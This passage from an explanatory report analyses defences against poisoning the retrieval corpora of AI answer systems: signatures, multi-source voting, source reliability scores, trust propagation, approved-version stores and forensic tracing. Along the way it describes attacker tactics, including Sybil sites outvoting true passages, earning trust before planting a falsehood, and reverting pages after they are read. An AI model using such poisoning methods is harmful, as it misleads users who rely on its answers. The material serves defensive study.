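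### Who published it, who altered it, and whether it is true

People use provenance to check who published a text, whether anyone has altered it since, and whether it is true. With a digital signature, they can check only the first two. The publisher uses a private key to turn the text's checksum into a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. Unlike a list of old checksums, signatures also work for new pages, because the publisher can sign each version.

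The table applies the three questions to cases described above, on the assumption that every publisher signs its pages.

| Case | Valid signature from the publisher? | Unaltered since it was signed? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image replaced on an expired domain | No, unless the buyer also got the key | No | No |
| False edit in a Wikipedia snapshot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germain's article | Yes | Yes | No |
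| Town's notice that the bridge is closed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both checks give the same result for Germain's article and the town's notice, although only the notice is true. The signature shows that the hot-dog ranking came from Germain's own website, which is a good reason to doubt it, but the reader or the system has to recognize that.

A signature also gives only limited information about where a text came from. It identifies a key, but someone else has to vouch that the key belongs to a particular newspaper or town. Wikipedia's signature on a snapshot would confirm that the text came from Wikipedia, but the person who made the edit might remain anonymous.

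Checking whether a text is true requires evidence from outside it, and a system's answer doesn't automatically reflect that evidence. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. The chatbots gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about those claims.

### Many websites with one owner

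Instead of checking whether a claim is true, a system can count how many sources agree on it. Carlini and colleagues mention accepting an image and its caption as training data only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker has to poison many sites. But one attacker can run many websites, just as one party can pose as many members of a blockchain or another network that decides by majority, which is known as a Sybil attack.

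In the RobustRAG example, 1931 beat 1948 by 8 votes to 2, a margin that was safe from any two planted texts. Suppose an attacker registers four domains and gets a page from each into the top ten, displacing four pages that supported 1931. The vote becomes 6 to 4 for 1948. The certificate was still correct, because it did not cover four planted texts. But the operator can't tell from it whether four is a lot for an attacker to plant, and the same is true of the limit in ReliabilityRAG's certificate.

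A system could count one vote per owner instead of one per website, but it would have to know who owns each site. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company that bought legitimate news sites and turned them into content farms, with AI-written articles, fake writers and plagiarism. The company claims 50 million page views a month. A reader who finds the same claim on several such sites may think several newsrooms have confirmed it.

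An attacker who buys an established site also gets its reputation, much as the buyer of an expired domain gets its place in a dataset. A filter that trusts old domains or well-known names would accept content from both. The filter's operator would need to notice the change of ownership and lower the site's rating, even though the address and perhaps the signing key stayed the same.

Requiring several sources would have kept Germain's article out, at least until he wrote a second one under another name. It would also keep out a true fact found only on the town's own website, which disadvantages honest publishers.

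### Scores for sources

Instead of giving every source the same weight, a system can learn which ones have been right before. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, give each source $i$ a reliability score $R_i$ and update it after every answer that draws on one of its documents $d$:

$$R_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} R_i + f(d) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ R_i - f(d) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

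$f(d)$ measures how much document $d$ contributed to the answer. Users say whether the answer was correct, or the system compares the answer with a known one. A reranker then adds the rescaled $f(d)$ to its own score for each document.

Lu and colleagues simulated six sources of Wikipedia documents and put wrong answers into some of the documents, varying the amount by source. With the scores, the system performed 10.7 per cent better than a conventional one using the same unreliable data. It also improved as it processed more questions, and approached the performance of a system with clean data.

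A consistently sloppy source is easier to catch than one that is accurate until the attack. Suppose a source contributes to 100 correct answers with $f(d) = 0.5$ each time, giving it a score of 50. If it then supplies a false opening year for the bridge and a user notices, its score falls only to 49.5. An attacker could therefore build up a high score on harmless questions, then supply false information on the one that matters.

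The scores are stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single administrator can secretly rewrite. This protects the calculation of the scores, but users can still submit wrong ratings, and the blockchain cannot detect when a user who called an answer correct was mistaken or lying. Each owner registers with a pair of keys, and anyone can generate more keys, so a source with a bad record might return under a new name. Starting every newcomer with a low score would discourage this but would also disadvantage honest newcomers.

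Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give scores to individual documents and spread a small amount of feedback to the rest. Their system, TrustPropRAG, links documents that support each other or come from the same source, and also those that contradict each other. It then chooses a trust score $\tau_i$ between 0 and 1 for every document so as to minimise

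$$\sum_{\text{support}} w_{ij} (\tau_i - \tau_j)^2 \;+\; \sum_{\text{contradict}} w_{ij} (\tau_i + \tau_j - 1)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{feedback}} (\tau_i - y_i)^2$$

The first sum brings the scores of supporting documents closer together, and the second discourages trusting both sides of a contradiction. In the third, $y_i$ is near 1 if users have marked document $i$ as reliable and near 0 if they have marked it as unreliable. The weights $w_{ij}$ give the system's confidence in each link, and $\lambda$ sets the influence of user feedback.

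Passage A and the planted text contradict each other about the year the bridge opened. The link between them records only that they disagree, so without feedback any two scores that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and the system could just as well trust the planted text. If a user marks passage A as reliable, the best scores are 1 for passage A and 0 for the planted text. If the attacker also marks the planted text as reliable, and all weights are 1, both documents score 2/3.

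The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, with feedback on 30 per cent of the documents. Half the questions had planted contradictions, written using PoisonedRAG's method.

| Version | Correct answers | Factual documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 31% | 51% |
| Feedback, not spread to other documents | 36% | 62% |
| Feedback spread over support and contradiction | 44% | 79% |
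| The same, with links between documents from one source | 49% | 92% |

The last row is too optimistic. These two collections don't record sources, so Li and Chen invented them, giving each source only factual or only false documents. Feedback on one document therefore showed whether every other document from the same source was true. The third row doesn't depend on this and still shows a clear gain. Spreading the feedback also made the system tolerant of labelling mistakes. On MS MARCO, it beat the version without feedback even when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. But those mistakes were random, and an attacker would aim false labels at the documents that matter.

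Comparing every pair of documents also becomes impractical as the corpus grows. The test corpora had between 805 and 1,037 documents, and the comparison took 10 to 18 minutes. At the same speed, it would take more than 200 years for the full Natural Questions corpus, which has 2.7 million passages, so an operator would have to compare only documents on the same subject. On the live web, a new page would also have no feedback when it first arrives, which is when an attacker wants the system to use it.

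### Approved versions

Inside an organisation, somebody can take responsibility for each document. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, describe a store in which an AI system may use only versions that a designated person has approved. Every version gets a checksum that covers its content, author, time and number, and is chained to the one before:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, \, x_n, \, \text{author}, \, \text{time}, \, n)$$

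Changing an old version changes its checksum, which is then no longer consistent with the later ones. The store also records which version the AI system read, so an auditor can reconstruct what a decision was based on. The design detects tampering but doesn't prevent it. An intruder who could rewrite the whole history could recompute every checksum, so a copy of the latest checksum should be kept somewhere else.

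ContextNest deals well with a problem that signatures can't detect: an old travel policy may be authentic and unaltered but no longer apply. In a 30-question test where outdated versions competed with current ones, 97 per cent of answers passed when the system used only approved versions, compared with 90 to 93 per cent for keyword search over all documents, a difference of one or two questions. The first author works for a company, PromptOwl, so a larger, independent test would be useful. The better argument for the design is that a system can't quote an outdated document it can't access.

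Requiring approval relies on the reviewer to judge whether a document is true. In the example from *ConfusedPilot*, a reviewer would have to approve Eve's false sales report before Copilot could use it, and a busy reviewer might let it through. The web has no such reviewers. An operator could restrict a system to a list of approved sites, but the system would then miss everything else.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its texts

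Records of this kind are most useful after something has gone wrong. An investigation can start with the sources cited under the answer, although a citation doesn't prove that the source shaped the answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tests this by removing each retrieved passage in turn and checking whether the answer changes. In its worked example, one cited source had little influence, while seven uncited sources changed the output. The number of influential sources partly reflects the method's threshold, which labels about half of the passages as influential for any question. With ten passages, the test also requires generating 11 answers instead of one.

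RAGForensics, a system from 2025, starts when someone doubts an answer, and has a language model look for the texts responsible. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to raise the alarm before the system answers. Their method, TRACE, uses gradients to measure how strongly each word in a passage $x$ affects the generator's readiness to begin an answer $y$:

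$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \big\rVert$$

Here $y$ is a fixed opening phrase. If the same influential words appear in several retrieved passages, the operator checks them with a second round of measurements, and words that pass are probably the attacker's answer. The operator needs white-box access to the generator to compute the gradients.

In tests on three generators, using PoisonedRAG's five poisoned texts per question, TRACE detected 95 to 100 per cent of attacks. A reimplementation of RAGForensics detected 85 to 99 per cent and took longer. This comparison used the settings that favour detection and did not count false alarms. With more balanced settings, TRACE detected 88 per cent of attacks and raised a false alarm for 13 per cent of clean questions. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, an operator would face about 130 false alarms for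 each real attack.

The false alarm rate rose to 39 per cent on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. Like GuardRAG, TRACE can mistake agreement among honest sources for an attack. It also misses small attacks, and would miss Germain's article, because it looks for words that recur in at least three passages.

An investigator who repeats a query may not retrieve the document that caused the bad answer. When Sulpovar and colleagues ran the same 50 queries several times on an embedding-based index with realistic settings, 80 per cent of the queries returned different documents on different runs. The system therefore has to record which documents it retrieves for each answer.

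For the live web, the operator needs to keep a full copy of the text as the generator received it, with the time and the address. An address and a checksum are not enough, because an attacker can change the page back after the system has read it, which is split-view poisoning in reverse. The checksum would then prove that the page had changed but not what it had said. Even with a full copy, the operator can't delete the page from someone else's website and can only block its address, and the attacker can publish the same claim at another one.
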